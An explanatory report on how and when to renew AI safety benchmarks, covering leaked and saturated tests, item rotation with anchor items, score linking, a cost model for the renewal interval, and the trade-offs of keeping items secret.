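OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, 18 months after releasing the test. Slower gains near the test's ceiling had prompted an audit, but leaked solutions may have been inflating scores long before that. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as an interim replacement, although it found some contamination there too. The research group Epoch AI still lists the older test but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Such a label is a simple way to warn readers about a flawed test that is still in use.

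### Why many safety tests are never renewed

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Only one updated his benchmark regularly. He believed a prompt was valid only until someone shared it, so he estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

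The benchmark developers knew that tests leak and saturate, but they had little incentive to update theirs and found it expensive. One had planned to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. The mental health researcher said that updates would need new data, which was hard to obtain.

Interviews with five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't establish how common regular updates are. Even if the five were a random sample, a result of one in five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The interviews are more useful for identifying obstacles. Li and colleagues suggest that bodies such as NIST could collect information about which benchmarks people use, which would address the lack of feedback.

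The developers who worked in industry relied on internal evaluations instead of published benchmarks. They updated these evaluations using attack tests, user logs and feedback. Companies therefore have better information about when to renew a test, but outsiders rarely see the results. Li and colleagues call for shared rules on when to update or retire a benchmark, with saturation or a growing difference from real-world inputs as possible triggers.

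Akhtar and colleagues similarly advise test makers to set these rules while designing a test. They suggest revising or retiring the test once the leading models' scores become statistically indistinguishable. This would detect saturation but not every kind of decay, so the rules also need to include a comparison with fresh inputs.

### Rotating items and linking scores

Exam boards have long had to produce new questions while keeping scores comparable from year to year. They draw different questions from a large pool for each sitting, a practice called item rotation. They also repeat some questions across sittings and use these anchor items to place the results on one scale. This is called score linking, or equating when the versions of the exam are similar enough for their scores to be interchangeable.

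Suppose a safety evaluator has a pool of 1,200 items, keeps 100 as anchors, and uses 300 of the others for each release, so every model gets 400 items.

| Release | Anchors | Unused items at the start | New items used | Unused items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1,100 | 300 | 800 |
| Second | 100 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| Third | 100 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Fourth | 100 | 200 | 200, plus 100 reused | 0 |

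The pool lasts for three full releases. To continue without reusing items, the evaluator has to write at least 100 more items before the fourth release and 300 for each release after that.

Rotation also makes one clean result weaker evidence. If a model passes all 300 new items, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. Using the other 1,100 items at once would lower the bound to about 0.27%, but would leave no unused items for the next model.

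How long the pool lasts depends on what counts as a release. Gray Swan lists five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If each model needed its own 300 items, the pool would run out at the fourth. The evaluator could instead test all five on the same batch, as long as no developer sees the items or uses the results to adjust a model before its test.

Setting a test item aside for a few years works less well for AI models than for exam candidates. Exam boards can sometimes reuse a question because most of the next candidates have never seen it, but an item that has leaked into an AI developer's data can stay there for every later model. Even a private item may reach the developer when an evaluator sends it through the developer's API. An agreement not to store or train on test traffic reduces this risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply.

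Anchors are particularly exposed because every model receives them. The evaluator can replace some of them in each release with items from the previous batch, so that consecutive releases always share anchors. Small errors in linking one release to the next can add up over a long series, so it helps to keep at least a few anchors throughout.

### Reading a linked score

If the evaluator randomly divides the original pool into batches, the batches differ in difficulty only by chance. Linking matters more once someone writes a new pool. Suppose two releases have the following results.

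| Model | Anchors passed | Other items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | 90 of 100 (90%) | 264 of 300 old items (88%) |
| New | 94 of 100 (94%) | 267 of 300 new items (89%) |

The new model scored four points higher on the anchors, so a simple link predicts that it would pass 92% of the old items, which would be its score on the old scale. It passed 89% of the new items, which suggests that these are three points harder.

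But the anchors may have leaked. If so, the new items could be no harder than the old ones, and the real improvement could be only one point. An evaluator can check by running the previous model on the new items. A score of about 85% would suggest that the new items are harder, while 88% would suggest that the anchors leaked.

White and colleagues keep at most 50 models on the LiveBench leaderboard and run them on the updated questions. This method fails if a company withdraws an old model or changes it without notice, so evaluators should still keep anchor questions and save each model's answers.

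A link based on 100 anchors is also imprecise. The standard error of the four-point improvement is between about two and four points, depending on how often the two models fail the same items. The evaluator should report this uncertainty with the linked score, and would need more anchors to measure small changes.

With results from many models, an evaluator can link releases more carefully using item response theory. The evaluator estimates the anchor items' difficulties separately in each release, then shifts one scale until the average difficulties match. If most anchors need a shift of about 0.4 and one needs 2.0, that item has probably changed and should be left out of the link. This comparison would not reveal a leak that affects all the anchors equally.

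### A simple cost model

How often to renew depends on what renewal costs and how quickly a stale test does harm. Suppose each renewal costs *c*, and the monthly loss from using an ageing test starts at zero and grows by *d* each month. If the evaluator renews every *T* months, the loss averages *dT*/2 a month, so

average monthly cost = *c*/*T* + *dT*/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, while the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

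*T* = √(2*c*/*d*)

With *c* = 60 and *d* = 5, the best interval is √24 months, or about five months. The units could be days of staff time, with the harm from bad decisions also converted to days.

| Interval | Renewal cost per month | Average loss per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 2.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 months | 20 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| 5 months | 12 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 8 months | 7.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
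| 12 months | 5 | 30 | 35 |

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured *d* for a safety test. However, a rough estimate may be good enough. Any interval from three to eight months gives a total cost at most about 12% above the minimum. If the true *d* were four times the estimate, the evaluator would renew half as often as they should, and the total cost would be 25% above the minimum.

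Tests can also fail suddenly. If a test has a 5% chance of failing each month, and a failed test causes a loss of 100 a month until someone renews it, the expected monthly loss also grows by about 5 a month at first, so the formula gives a similar answer.

The best interval should differ between tests. Attackers keep looking for ways round safeguards, so *d* is probably high for a test of resistance to attacks. It is probably lower for a test of whether a chatbot recognises the symptoms of a heart attack. The model also leaves out the time needed to build a replacement, which matters a lot for a test like Zero Energy.

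### Objections to frequent renewal

Regular changes to a test can make trends hard to interpret. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, compared with 2.8% in a November 2026 contest. The drop does not show that models became safer, because the models, targets and entrants all differed. Keeping some items as anchors and rerunning old models can preserve a trend, with some added uncertainty. Keeping every item would avoid that uncertainty, but the comparison would have little value if newer models had trained on the items. Evaluators can also compare models within one contest, where the models face similar attackers and targets.

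Cost is a stronger objection to renewal for small academic teams than for large AI companies. Replacing only some of the questions lowers the cost. White and colleagues expected to run at most 50 models on about 200 questions a month, or 10,000 answers, and considered this easily affordable for their institutions. Expert-written safety items cost far more to produce, so a team with little money may do better to publish an expiry date and retire the test then. The companies and regulators that rely on a test could also pay for its renewal, since they bear much of the risk from a misleading score.

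Outsiders can't check whether hidden items are fair, varied or correctly scored. Although the problems in SWE-bench Verified were public, it took a large audit to identify the faulty ones. Government secrecy could make such checks even harder. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that US agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for assessing frontier models.

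Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing part of the test. *FORTRESS* (2025), which covers risks to national security and public safety, has a public set of items and a private one. If evaluators split the items at random, outsiders can judge the quality of the private items from the public ones, and a model that does much better on the public set may have trained on it. Evaluators can also publish items after retiring them. LiveBench publishes its questions sooner, a month after introducing them, so most of the test is public while it is still in use. Some items, such as detailed questions about weapons, are too dangerous to publish, but independent reviewers could inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement.

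New items can also share the old items' flaws, such as relying on cue words or a single language, if a team writes them to the same specification. Comparing scores on the old and new items would not reveal the problem.

The evaluator can reserve part of each batch for items from outside the specification. In the schedule above, 240 of the 300 new items might follow the old design, while 60 come from recent incidents, attack contests and real conversations. Scoring the 60 separately keeps results on the other 240 comparable with earlier batches. Even with no failures among the 60, the upper bound on the failure rate for such items would still be about 5%, so they are mainly useful for finding new kinds of failure, which the evaluator can then test with more items.

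These sources also have limits. An incident provides a test item only if someone notices it, and contest entrants concentrate on the behaviours that win prizes. In the 2025 contest, the organisers chose all 44 target behaviours and released them in four waves. Letting entrants propose their own targets would widen the search, but judges would then have to decide which results were really harmful.
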